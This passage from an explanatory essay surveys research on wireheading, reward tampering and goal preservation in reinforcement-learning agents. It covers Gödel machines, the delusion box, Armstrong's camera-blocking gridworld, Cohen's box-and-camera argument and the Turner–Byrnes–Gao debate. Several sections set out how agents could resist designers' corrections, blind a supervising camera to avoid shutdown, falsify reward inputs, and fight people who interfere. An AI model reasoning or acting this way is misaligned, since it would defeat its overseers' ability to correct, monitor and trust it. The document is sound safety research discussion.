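This is why a realistic chess agent would understand the bug but not exploit it. The agent judges the future by its current goal, and if it rewrote that goal, its successor would be content with any move and would win fewer games.

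The realistic agent can still make harmless edits, such as rewriting its code to run faster while choosing equally good moves. Designers don't have to penalise self-modification, and it would be hard to write a penalty that blocked the bad edits but allowed the useful ones. The theorem doesn't rule out a successor that would act badly in situations the agent believes it will never reach, but that shouldn't matter as long as the agent is right.

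Everitt and colleagues admit that part of the theorem is nearly tautological, since an agent that foresees its edits correctly and judges them by its original goal will naturally do well by that goal. Their new result is that every optimal policy is safe, however the agent breaks ties. Hibbard (2011) had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent would not modify itself if it changed its policy only for a strict improvement. He thought this condition reasonable, since there is little point in an edit that brings no benefit. But under that condition even the ignorant agent would not modify itself, because it rates modifying itself and staying the same as equally good.

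### Earlier arguments for keeping a goal

The idea of judging an edit by one's present goal is older than these theorems. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms describing its hardware, initial code, environment and utility function. It rewrites its code only after proving that doing so now would bring more utility than keeping the code and continuing to search. It can even replace its utility function, but only after proving that the new one is better by the standards of the old one.

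This protects the machine's goal, whatever it is. Schmidhuber's typical utility function was the expected sum of future rewards. He noted that if the most rewarding course were to repeat a single action that stimulated the machine's pleasure centre, the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He called such environments "uninteresting". An office in which a robot can reach its own reward program might well be one of them, and the robot could do the same without breaking the Gödel machine's rule.

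Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, extended the argument for keeping a goal to almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems. He called goal preservation a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, he imagined an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them, perhaps at an arsonist's suggestion. Its future self would then work against everything it now cares about, so it has good reason to guard against such a change.

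Unlike the agent that resets its utility function, Omohundro's chess robot can inflate its score without editing its goal. The robot counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to make the register as large as possible, it can add to the register directly instead of playing chess. A strong drive to preserve that goal would only make the problem worse. Omohundro thought the problem would disappear if designers stated the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world.

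Omohundro doubted that barriers would stop an agent from editing itself. If an edit served the agent's goals, he expected the agent to look for a way around any barrier, perhaps by building a second agent to run the computations it couldn't run itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the Gödel machine to language models and tries to put the goal out of reach by supplying the utility function as read-only data. If Omohundro is right, this protection would work best in an agent that didn't want to change its goal.

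In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring published a formula equivalent to the realistic agent's. Their paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes an agent whose code is part of the world it acts on. The agent rates every future with its original utility function, but assumes that whatever code it would be running by then will choose its later actions.

### What the realistic agent has to get right

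Theorem 16 assumes that the agent knows what each edit will do to it. Everitt and colleagues hoped that later work would replace this assumption with an agent that learns the consequences of its edits. They also let the agent make any edit at any time, and argue that the theorem would also cover a weaker agent with fewer edits available. This seems right if fewer edits are the only difference, but a weaker agent may also know less about what its edits do, and it is doubtful that the theorem covers that case.

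Even an agent that judges the risks correctly might gamble with its goal. Suppose the chess agent finds a change to its code that would probably raise its average reward from 0.5 to 0.6, but might corrupt its utility function and leave it earning 0.05. If q is the chance of corruption, the change is worth making when

0.6(1 − q) + 0.05q > 0.5

which holds for any q below about 18 per cent. A realistic agent would accept a 15 per cent chance of wrecking its goal in return for somewhat better chess. Its designers might not, particularly if the corrupted agent could do more harm than lose games.

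Requiring proof makes the Gödel machine more careful, but Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must pass up every improvement it can't prove, including real improvements that have no proof. He also notes that hardware makes errors, so a practical machine could only prove that a rewrite would help with a certain probability.

The model's second assumption is that nobody outside the agent responds to its edits. The agent's observations, including its reward, depend on its actions in the world and never directly on changes to its own code. In the *Simpleton Gambit*, a thought experiment that breaks this assumption, an agent can get an extremely high reward, but only by turning itself into something that can never again do anything except a default action. Imagine someone who can read the chess agent's code promises it a reward of 1 at every step if it replaces itself with a program that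 always types the same move. Under the agent's present goal, the offer is worth 10 and honest chess is worth 5, so a realistic agent accepts. If the promise is false, the agent ends up with almost no reward and can no longer do anything about it.

Omohundro had already listed three exceptions to goal preservation. They lie outside the model for much the same reason, which is that the utility function is a physical thing that takes up space and that others may be able to inspect. The first is a goal that refers to the agent's own stored utility function, which he considered too obscure for anyone to want to build. The second is a utility function so large that the agent saves resources by deleting parts it doesn't expect to use. The third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, is more plausible. An agent might serve its old goal very well by giving itself a desire to retaliate against anyone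 who harms it, even when retaliating harms the agent too, and then showing this new goal to its rivals to deter them.

An agent that keeps its utility function can still corrupt what that function is based on. The realistic chess agent still values the reward it receives, so it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. Everitt and colleagues say their theorem doesn't exclude this, and Ring and Orseau make the same point about the Gödel machine.

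### Resistance to correction

An agent that protects its goal from its own edits may also protect it from its designers. Suppose the can-collecting robot has learned to tip out its bin and collect the same cans again, which earns it an average of 0.5 per step. The designers notice and prepare an update that rewards only new cans, which will reduce the robot's average to 0.1 per step. At γ = 0.9, the robot's discounted future reward is 5 without the update and 1 with it. A realistic robot would give up to 4 points of that reward to stop the designers from changing its code.

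Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to accept correction, and Everitt and colleagues list the lack of it first among the realistic agent's problems. Their performance measure assumes that the original utility function captures what the designers want. Resistance to change protects against accidents when that assumption holds, but the agent resists just as firmly when the function is wrong and needs correcting.

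The ignorant agent has an advantage here, since it doesn't foresee that a correction will change its behaviour and so has no reason to resist one. Something similar may be true of ordinary learning algorithms. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, a summary of research by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt, considers agents whose actions a human may override. Depending on their training objective, some standard agents ignore the possibility of an override, which makes them corrigible. But the same ignorance would also let an agent damage itself by accident.

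Building an agent that learns its goal as it goes along may not avoid the problem. If learning simply replaces one utility function with another, a realistic agent judges the replacement by the old one and may edit itself to stop learning. It might also remove any tendency to try random actions, since experiments usually lower the reward it expects in the short run. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when certain agents face a conflict of this kind over learning their values, and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

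Daniel Dewey proposed a different arrangement in 2011. His agent starts with many possible utility functions and a rule for changing how much weight each one gets as evidence comes in. *Value learners and wireheading* describes the agent as scoring each possible future by the weights that would hold if that future came about. This resembles the hedonistic agent's use of a later goal, but the rule for changing the weights stays fixed, so it can serve as the agent's present goal, and a realistic agent would have reason to preserve it. The agent might still gain by steering towards evidence for a goal that is easy to satisfy, unless the rule prevents that.

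### Where an actor-critic agent fits

Everitt and colleagues link the hedonistic result to reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning agents try to obtain high utility at each step as it comes. The link is loose, because their chess agent has a utility function between the reward and its decisions, and an actor-critic agent has no exact equivalent. The closest parts are the reward program and the critic, and the agent may treat editing one differently from editing the other.

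The critic learns to predict the reward signal that will actually arrive, whatever reward program is running by then. If the robot earns 0.1 per step from honest work, an accurate critic values that work at 1. If the robot can rewrite the program to return 1 at every step, an accurate critic values the rewrite at 10. The robot's present critic, working exactly as it was trained to, therefore favours the rewrite, as the hedonistic agent does.

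The robot would respond differently to a chance to edit its critic. Suppose it could make the critic score every situation 10 without changing the scale or the reward program. It would then wander about and collect few cans, earning perhaps 0.01 per step. An accurate critic that predicted this would value the edit at only 0.1, so the robot would decline it for the same reason that the realistic chess agent declines to use the bug. A single agent can therefore be hedonistic about its reward program and realistic about its critic.

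This assumes the critic is accurate, but a critic has no direct evidence about an edit the agent has never made. A model-free robot with no model of its own code would be closer to the ignorant agent, since its estimates reflect how it has behaved so far. Byrnes's agent, which refuses to short the wire behind its button, reasons more like the realistic agent, because it uses its current critic to judge changes to that critic. But if the agent is still learning, trying such a change once and being rewarded could end its reluctance, as it could with the wire.

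## Why might an agent falsify what its reward is based on?

An agent that keeps its goal can still collect reward it hasn't earned by changing the information the reward depends on. If the can-collecting robot sent a false reading down the cable from its scale, the reward program would run exactly as written and return the reward for a full bin.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau studied this in 2011 with an imaginary device called the delusion box. It sits between the world and the agent, runs a small program on every observation from the world, and passes the result to the agent. At first the program changes nothing. But at every step the agent supplies a new program for the box along with its ordinary action, so it can choose what it will observe.

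To find out which kinds of agent would use the box, they compared four versions of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its experience, gives more weight to worlds with shorter descriptions, and picks the action with the highest expected score. The four versions differ only in what they score and how much weight they give to later scores.

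The reinforcement-learning version scores reward, which arrives as part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and r̄ the average reward the agent expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Ignoring it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes perfect reward in any world that has no box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

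P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure, and possibly sooner. An agent that expects 0.9 may wait until it is about 91 per cent sure.

The goal-seeking version gets a single point when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the point loses half its value with each step of delay. Suppose that reaching the goal takes ten steps, but three steps of invented observations would look the same. Inventing the observations is worth P/8 and reaching the goal is worth 1/1024, so this agent tries the box as soon as P is above 1/128. The prediction-seeking version scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it sets the box to show something completely predictable.

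Only the knowledge-seeking version has a reason to leave the box alone. It tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, and it learns nothing about the world from a box that returns whatever the agent told it to. Ring and Orseau suggested that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It would behave as designed, but it would have no particular reason to collect cans, and it might take the office apart to learn what happens. Their argument for its good behaviour is informal and assumes an agent that already knows its world, though they expected an agent that was still learning to behave similarly.

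They compared using the box to human drug use. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, which blinds them, but the reinforcement-learning agent only has to overwrite its reward. It could leave its other observations intact and remain as well informed about the world as before.

### Blocks and a camera

The agent gets the delusion box ready-made and gives up nothing by using it. *A toy model of the control problem* (Stuart Armstrong, 2015) describes a robot that has to work with ordinary objects. The robot moves around a small grid and can push six blocks towards a hole in the bottom right corner. Its designers want one block in the hole. They give it a reward of 1 at the end if a block is there, minus a tiny penalty for each step. A camera in the bottom left corner looks along the bottom row, and a simple controller switches the robot off as soon as the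 camera shows a block in the hole.

Because of a small amount of noise, each block in the hole has only a 0.99 chance of earning the reward. The robot's chance of getting the reward is 0.99 with one block, 1 − 0.01² = 0.9999 with two, and 0.999999999999 with all six, so it does slightly better with every extra block. If its model of the world includes the camera and the controller, it can push one block into the camera's line of sight, push the other five into the hole, and push the blocking one in last. The controller detects a block and switches the robot off only after that last push.

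The scheme gains less than 0.01, so a penalty of even 0.001 per step would cancel the gain after ten extra steps. One reader who experimented with an early demo reported that, under Armstrong's rules, the robot's best move was to do exactly what the humans wanted. Others pointed out that the designers could penalise extra blocks, or end the run whenever something blocked the camera. Either change would solve the problem in this grid, where the designers can list everything the robot might do.

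Armstrong later programmed a simplified version, which he described in *Toy model of the AI control problem*. His program calculates the value of every action in every position by working backwards from the results, and the number of passes it makes determines how far ahead the robot effectively plans.

| Planning depth | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Moves at random |
| 3 | Crashes itself quickly, to limit its losses |
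| 6 | Pushes one box into the hole, and the controller switches it off |
| 17 | Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes |
| 20 | Blocks the camera and pushes in all the boxes |

The reward was the same at every depth. Anyone who tested the robot only at depth 6 would have seen it do its job and stop, with no hint of what it would do at depth 17.

*MONA* (2025) includes a version of this world called Camera Dropbox, in which an agent can get much more reward by blocking the camera. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and the run ends when the camera sees a box go in. A run lasts at most 50 steps, which subtract 0.5 in total, so blocking the camera to get a second box in always increases the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that an agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, blocked the camera and scored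 twice in 91.5 per cent of cases, and did what the designers intended in 7.7 per cent.

In both worlds, though, the camera informs the supervisor and isn't used to calculate the reward. The robot earns its extra reward by actually moving blocks, and it blinds the camera so that nobody stops it.

### Tiles that change what the agent sees

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, let agents falsify the inputs to their reward. They used AIXIjs, a browser simulator, to run an approximation of AIXI that plans by sampling possible futures. The agent moves around a grid between 7 and 20 squares wide, looking for a dispenser that gives reward with a fixed probability. It gets a small penalty for each move and a larger one for bumping into a wall.

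The grid also contains a blue tile that tampers with part of the reward process when the agent steps on it. An existing version replaced the reward signal with a number of about 10¹⁶. Majha and colleagues added three more versions. One rewrote the reward function so that every situation scored the maximum. Another replaced the agent's observations so that the agent seemed to be surrounded by dispensers wherever it went. The third replaced the procedure that produces observations, with the same effect.

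Agents that planned far enough ahead chose the tile in all four versions, while those that didn't sometimes missed it. Majha and colleagues had predicted this from diagrams of what affects what. Falsifying observations can increase an agent's reward only if the reward function works from observations. If the reward depended directly on the true state of the grid, imaginary dispensers would not increase it. But a real reward function always works from some measurement of the world, such as the reading from the robot's scale.

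These experiments test planning more than discovery, because the experimenters built the tile into the simulator and the planner treated it as another square with a very large payoff. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents that learn. It gave agents in grid puzzles an extra action that tampered with their own satisfaction signal. They solved the puzzle in 2 of 80 runs with that action available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a harder puzzle, the researchers expected 6 of 20 agents to succeed even with the action available, but none did.

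Majha and colleagues also considered a cleaning robot that loses reward whenever it sees a mess, so it can improve its score by closing its eyes. Its designers might instead base the reward on what the robot believes about the room, since closing its eyes gives it no reason to think the mess has gone. However, the robot stores its beliefs in memory too, so it might edit a stored belief or the routine that updates it. Majha and colleagues didn't test either kind of edit, and left open whether an agent that updated its beliefs perfectly would have any reason to try one.

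### The box and the camera

In most of these small worlds, the experimenters decided what the reward depended on and gave the agent an easy way to tamper. An agent in the real world would have to learn from experience what its reward depends on. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the problem begins with this learning. They write that such an agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent", where the message is the reward and the referent is whatever the designers meant it to report.

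In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, so the designers don't have the usual worry about measuring the wrong thing. They point a camera at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designers hope the agent will learn which actions raise the number and so make the world better.

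But the agent can explain its rewards in at least two ways. Either the reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the box is further from the agent's computation than the camera is. (Some models are even more proximal, such as one in which the reward equals whatever number arrives down a particular wire.) As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models predict every reward perfectly, so more experience of the same kind doesn't help the agent tell which is correct.

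Suppose the agent starts out 90 per cent confident that its reward is the number on the box and 10 per cent confident that it is the number the camera sees. A thousand ordinary rewards leave these figures unchanged. Then the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4, and it receives a reward of 1. If such a misreading has a one-in-a-thousand chance under the box model, the odds of the box model to the camera model are now 0.9 × 0.001 to 0.1, so the agent is about 99 per cent confident in the camera model.

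The designers wired the reward to follow the camera whenever its number differs from the box's, so the test could not have favoured the box. An agent that concludes that the camera determines its reward is correct, and a better agent would reach that conclusion sooner. *Environmental goals* describes a similar ambiguity between seeing an apricot and having one, which an AI could exploit by putting a television screen in front of its sensor.

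### Six assumptions

The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen discusses in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* and in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

| | Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person | It thinks of both the box and the camera |
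| 2 | It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | It runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test |
| 3 | It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model | It doesn't dismiss the camera without evidence |
| 4 | Testing the two models is cheap | A sheet of paper is enough |
| 5 | It can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, if it has a rich enough choice of actions | Some plan gives it lasting control of what the camera sees |
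| 6 | It can beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible | People fail to stop it |

The first four assumptions lead to an agent that knows tampering works. The last two are needed because somebody would soon take the piece of paper away, so the agent must be able to stop people from interfering. Cohen and colleagues argue that it would then compete with people for energy.

Assumptions 3 and 4 seem to carry most of the weight, since the first two come close to describing what a capable agent is. How much they have to carry depends on how long the agent plans for. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, and a test uses up one step. If the camera model is right, the agent can earn 1 instead of 0.6 at each of the T steps that remain. With p as its confidence in the camera, the test pays when

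p × 0.4 × T > 0.6, or p > 1.5/T

A patient agent should run the test even if it thinks the camera model is much less likely than the other model. If it cares about the next million steps, a chance of more than about 1.5 in a million is enough, whereas an agent that cares about only five steps needs to be 30 per cent confident.

The calculation changes if the test is risky. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that people notice the paper and shut the agent down for good. The possible loss now grows with T, like the possible gain, and even a very patient agent needs to be about 1.5 per cent confident in the camera hypothesis before it tries the test. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find an easy, unobtrusive test, and doubts that human operators could block every such test. This is plausible, but it concerns agents that don't yet exist.

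Cohen's essay gives rough probabilities that the assumptions fail in very advanced agents whose developers aren't trying to avoid them. He deliberately leaned towards optimism. He gave a 40 per cent chance that assumption 2 fails in at least 40 per cent of such agents, partly because he had designed a theoretical agent that violates it. He gave a 25 per cent chance that assumption 3 fails in at least 35 per cent of them, and a 30 per cent chance that assumption 4 fails in at least 30 per cent. He gave only a 10 per cent chance that every such agent violates at least one of the six assumptions. These guesses show which assumptions he thinks are most likely to fail.

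### Would the agent favour the intended reading?

Cohen agrees that some agents would assume the model their designers intended, which would be safer for the designers. An agent that has only ever seen chess positions can explain its rewards by assuming that the world is a chessboard and winning is rewarded. To suspect anything else, it would have to imagine a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records the result. That description is much longer, and an agent that prefers short descriptions would never test it.

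AIXI halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit in its description. If the camera model takes 10 more bits to describe than the box model, it starts at about one in a thousand, and an agent planning for a million steps should still run a safe test. At 30 extra bits, it starts at about one in a billion, and the test isn't worth using a step on. For this agent, the test stops being worthwhile at around 19 extra bits.

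Cohen expects the gap to be small for an agent that does useful work in the world. Such an agent already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers, and the idea that its own reward comes through one of them adds little to that model. He also argues that an agent that dismissed this idea without evidence would probably dismiss other reasonable ideas too, which would make it less competent. This seems right for an agent that learns its model of the world from broad experience, but designers could still build in a specific bias if they can find out how.

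One of Cohen's interviewers suggested doing that by having the designers hold the paper in front of the camera themselves during training and tell the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the message has to reach the agent in some way, perhaps through a button that the designers press. The agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees except when somebody presses the button. That model fits the new data as well as the intended one does, though it takes slightly longer to describe. Cohen thought that enough measures like this might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, and said he would like people to investigate.

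### Would the agent run the test?

An agent might also be unable to run the test. If it stopped receiving rewards after training, and knew this, the two models would never again make different predictions about anything it could observe. Cohen admits that he had assumed, without saying so, that a test is possible. He expects such an agent to maximise a weighted average of the rewards the two models predict. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and guard it, and it would also work hard to raise the number on the box. If there were enough resources for both, the designers would get much of what they wanted, even though the agent still tampered with its camera.

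A more basic doubt is that an agent able to run the test might not want to. A reader of Cohen's essay compared such an agent to a monk who realises that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but declines them because he also realises that taking them would redirect his goals towards the drug. Byrnes's agent refuses to short the wire behind its button for much the same reason.

Cohen answers a similar objection with the example of an agent that plays a series of new video games, fifty times each. It can't know in advance what counts as success, so to do well it has to treat the score as evidence about what it should be doing, try things out, and then pursue whatever raises the score. Cohen calls this deliberately optimising reward. He argues that an agent that has found this strategy effective in games would at least consider it elsewhere, and would discover that it works there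 too.

The monk is in a different position because he already knows what he values and doesn't need a drug to find out. Cohen's argument is strong for an agent that is still working out its goal from its rewards, since declining the test would mean turning down information about that goal. It is weaker for an agent whose training has already given it firm preferences. Such an agent could use the score as a clue in an unfamiliar game, as people do, without wanting high scores for their own sake.

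## Would training produce an agent that wants the reward itself?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that training would typically give agents preferences about something other than reward. He was arguing against a belief he had found in textbooks and once held himself, that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to get as much reward as they can.

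Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. We can't tell whether a robot that collects a thousand cans and earns a thousand points is a reward optimiser, because it has never faced that choice.

### What reward strengthens

Turner's example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The first bite releases reward in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "these friends are good company" and "the pizza shop is nearby." If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would grow stronger too. But the reward doesn't create thoughts about reward in someone who was thinking only about pizza.

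He applies the same reasoning to a robot that puts rubbish in a bin. A person presses a button after each success, which updates the robot's network. While the robot works, the network is probably representing the rubbish, the bin and the robot's arm, so the updates strengthen habits that involve those things. When the robot later learns what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more often, but nothing in its training has made that outcome attractive.

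The actor's update rule fits this account, since it changes the probability of the action the agent has just taken. Suppose the can-collecting robot has a one-in-a-million chance of overwriting its stored reward on each shift. Over 10,000 shifts, the chance that it ever does so is about 1 per cent. About 99 per cent of such robots would finish training without ever receiving a reward for tampering, whether that reward was 10 points or 10 million.

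Turner accepts that a robot that hit the button by chance early in training would become more likely to hit it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict how pressing it would change its motives. He expects that the robot would then decline to press it, because doing so would turn it into a button-presser that no longer puts rubbish away. The realistic chess agent declines to use the bug in its interface for much the same reason.

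Some theorems seem to contradict this because they guarantee that a learning algorithm will end up with the policy that earns the most reward. But for an agent learning from its own experience, the guarantee applies only if the agent tries every action, and a real agent that did this would soon die. Turner argues that the same guarantee would force people to become drug addicts. If cocaine on another continent brought an enormous reward, the updates would spread its value backwards through every situation leading up to it, until the agent got on a plane.

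A second objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should select for agents that want reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly want other things. He also imagines an agent that gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object. Selecting for reward then also selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. This seems right as long as the three always coincide. If training includes cases where the agent can earn reward without reaching the goal, selection starts to favour one motive over another.

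Turner was writing mainly about model-free methods that adjust the policy directly, such as PPO and REINFORCE. He expected similar conclusions to hold for many model-based agents, but not for AIXI, which maximises reward by definition. He also thought capable agents would probably acquire some desire for reward, as people seem to, but that it would be weaker than their other desires.

In 2025 Turner withdrew one of his arguments, which asked why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the blue walls of the room it was working in. A language model has already been trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore already be reasoning about how to score well, and training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't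 produce it spontaneously. To prove him wrong, a trained system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks, and try to influence the reward signal itself.

### Refusing the drug

Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Byrnes uses this example in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* to show how an agent's choices can depart from its reward function. The brain's reward function would return a high reward for the drug, but the choice depends on the critic's score, which is low for the plan of taking it.

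Suppose the critic scores the drug at −5, and a dose would bring a reward of 10 and no reward afterwards. The person declines, so the score stays at −5. If somebody slipped the drug into the person's drink, the error δ would be 10 − (−5) = 15. At the learning rate of 0.5 used for the can-collecting robot, the score would rise to 2.5 after one dose, and the person would then want another. Real addiction usually takes longer, but exposure to the drug can undo a person's refusal in a similar way.

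The example is an imperfect test of whether people maximise reward. Addictive drugs can ruin people's health and lose them jobs and friends, so somebody who cared only about lifetime reward might refuse them too. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, one participant suggested that evolution gave people their attachment to the real world, so a machine with only its own training would lack it. Byrnes replied that evolution often works through learning. For example, evolution gave people a fear of heights because falls can kill them, and each person learns from that fear to keep away from edges.

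People also change their reward function to suit their critic. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. Most people would approve, but they are judging from the agent's point of view. Someone who had written the reward function to produce a certain behaviour would see an agent rewriting it to protect a different behaviour.

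Byrnes develops this worry in an earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He describes a learning agent as a planner with desires plus a "little demon" that keeps editing those desires to match the reward signal. People don't mind some edits of this kind, such as coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but they would mind very much if their brain gradually stopped them loving their children. Byrnes expects a planner that understood its situation to sabotage the demon by default, unless training had somehow made it value being edited.

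Turner's rubbish-collecting robot might therefore seize the button after all. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the 2022 essay, said the robot would probably want control of the button to stop anyone changing its values. Pope counts this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. The robot would be willing to leave the button unpressed, but its designers would still have lost control of their reward process.

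### Tampering as the best policy

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, agreed with Turner that a trained policy need not care about reward, but disagreed that this makes wireheading unlikely. The reward machinery is part of the world the agent acts on, so some possible policies earn high reward by tampering with that machinery instead of doing the task.

Gao doubts that any of these policies wants "reward" as such, because no single thing in the machine corresponds to the word. A policy that overwrites the memory cell wants a large number in the cell, which is a fact about the world, just as a can being in a bin is. It might keep wanting the number even after somebody disconnected the cell from the learning algorithm. So wireheading only requires the learning algorithm to select a policy that aims at the wrong part of the world, and the policy needs no special desire for reward.

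Tampering policies earn the most reward, so Gao expects a sufficiently powerful learning algorithm to choose one. Whether a particular algorithm does so depends on how powerful the algorithm is (not the policy it finds), how easily a policy can tamper, and which kinds of policy the algorithm tends to favour. He explains human behaviour in the same way. The brain's reward circuitry is simple, so the rest of the brain can usually keep it in check by keeping tempting rewards out of reach. Addiction occurs when the rest of the brain fails to foresee the effect of a drug.

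A reader objected that learning can only use feedback from what the agent actually did. If a program takes one branch of its code, the gradient shows how to improve that branch but not how the other would have turned out. A clever policy could therefore avoid tampering indefinitely, however strong the learning algorithm. Gao answered that a learning algorithm doesn't have to work by nudging the current policy, and could instead have its own model of the world and choose policies to try, as a careful experimenter would. A less extreme version would resemble a brain whose reward circuitry planned ahead and steered its owner towards things the owner hadn't yet recognised as addictive.

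Turner's account seems more accurate for algorithms that learn by small updates to what the agent just did. But Gao argues that nothing guarantees all future algorithms will be limited in this way.

### Exploration and planning

Some tasks offer no reward until the agent has taken a long series of correct steps, so researchers build agents that try unfamiliar things. These agents are also more likely to discover tampering. One reader of Turner's essay proposed a test in which an agent does a simple task near its starting point while an automatic system elsewhere in the grid sets a row of buttons. The pattern of buttons determines the reward. The pattern matches how well the agent did the task in 99 per cent of runs and is random in the other 1 per cent.

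The reader expected an ordinary agent trained by gradient descent to learn the task and never touch the buttons, if pressing them at random usually led to a very bad reward. The reader predicted that a model-based agent would learn to set the buttons in a sizeable fraction of cases, and that an agent designed for thorough exploration would set them much more often, to gain that last 1 per cent. Turner said these sounded somewhat like predictions he would make. He added that if the buttons were hard to reach, an agent that became clever before finding them would not want to rush over and press them.

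Ordinary model-free training might also produce an agent that pursues reward more flexibly than the training method does. In the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern gives a contrasting example of a simple network with no inputs that chooses between two levers. REINFORCE trains it to pull the left one, which gives a reward. If the experimenters then stop the training and swap the levers, the network keeps pulling the left one without reward, because it has learned an action and doesn't respond to reward at all.

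Gwern then supposes that the experimenters use the same algorithm to train a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches to the other one, even though its parameters are frozen. It behaves as if it were working out the probability of a swap. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, and the initial probability that the levers have just been swapped is one in a thousand. Each failure is four times as likely if they have. Five failures multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, which makes a swap slightly more likely than not.

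This is good evidence against the view that a model-free algorithm can produce only habits. It doesn't show that the network would choose reward over its task, because in the two-lever experiment the task is to get the reward. To test that, the experimenters would have to give the network a way to get the reward without pulling the correct lever.

In the same discussion, Seth Herd, who has studied dopamine and decision-making in the brain, makes the broader claim that an agent would optimise reward if it chose the actions with the highest predicted total of future reward and was clever enough to predict accurately. People appear to be a counterexample, since they sacrifice themselves for others, and most say they would refuse to enter an "experience machine" that gave them a perfect simulated life. Herd thinks people make these choices because they miscalculate future rewards. They imagine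 only a few vivid outcomes, and the thought of a grieving family outweighs all the pleasures they fail to imagine. He expects more capable planners to make fewer such mistakes.

Herd's conclusion follows if the agent's predictions of reward are accurate for plans it has never tried, but training doesn't ensure that. Byrnes also considers agents that plan ahead using predicted reward, and concludes that such an agent is "generally not" trying to maximise the reward signal, because its critic has learned to value things like cans or button presses.

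### Where the credit goes

In the discussion of *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes says he and Turner are both right. Turner refutes the idea that every advanced agent would inevitably want its reward button pressed. Byrnes claims only that programmers could make an agent want this by setting up its training with a visible button and a few demonstrations.

Programmers could also arrange training to avoid such a desire. In one of Byrnes's examples, the agent sends an email, and the programmers sometimes pause it while they read the email and choose a score. They then restart the agent and deliver the reward directly. To the agent, the reward comes straight after sending the email, with no button press or smiling face in between to which it could attribute the reward. Byrnes expects a good email to feel satisfying to this agent, as swallowing food does to a hungry person. But he doesn't think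 this would make the agent safe. Since the programmers can reward only what looks good to them, the agent may learn to value seeming to do the task and to avoid getting caught misbehaving.

Byrnes's earlier essay distinguishes a weak desire for reward, in which the agent prefers more reward if everything else is equal, from a strong one, in which it cares about nothing else. He thinks almost all people have something like the weak desire and hardly anyone has the strong one. He gives several reasons why a learning agent might be similar:

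- Learning gives most of the credit to whatever slightly precedes an unexpected reward, and the reward signal itself arrives too late to get much of it.
- Once the agent can predict a reward from familiar things, there is little credit left for anything it discovers later. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers".
- The learning system may favour simple sensory signals over abstract ideas, and "my reward signal" is a fairly abstract idea.

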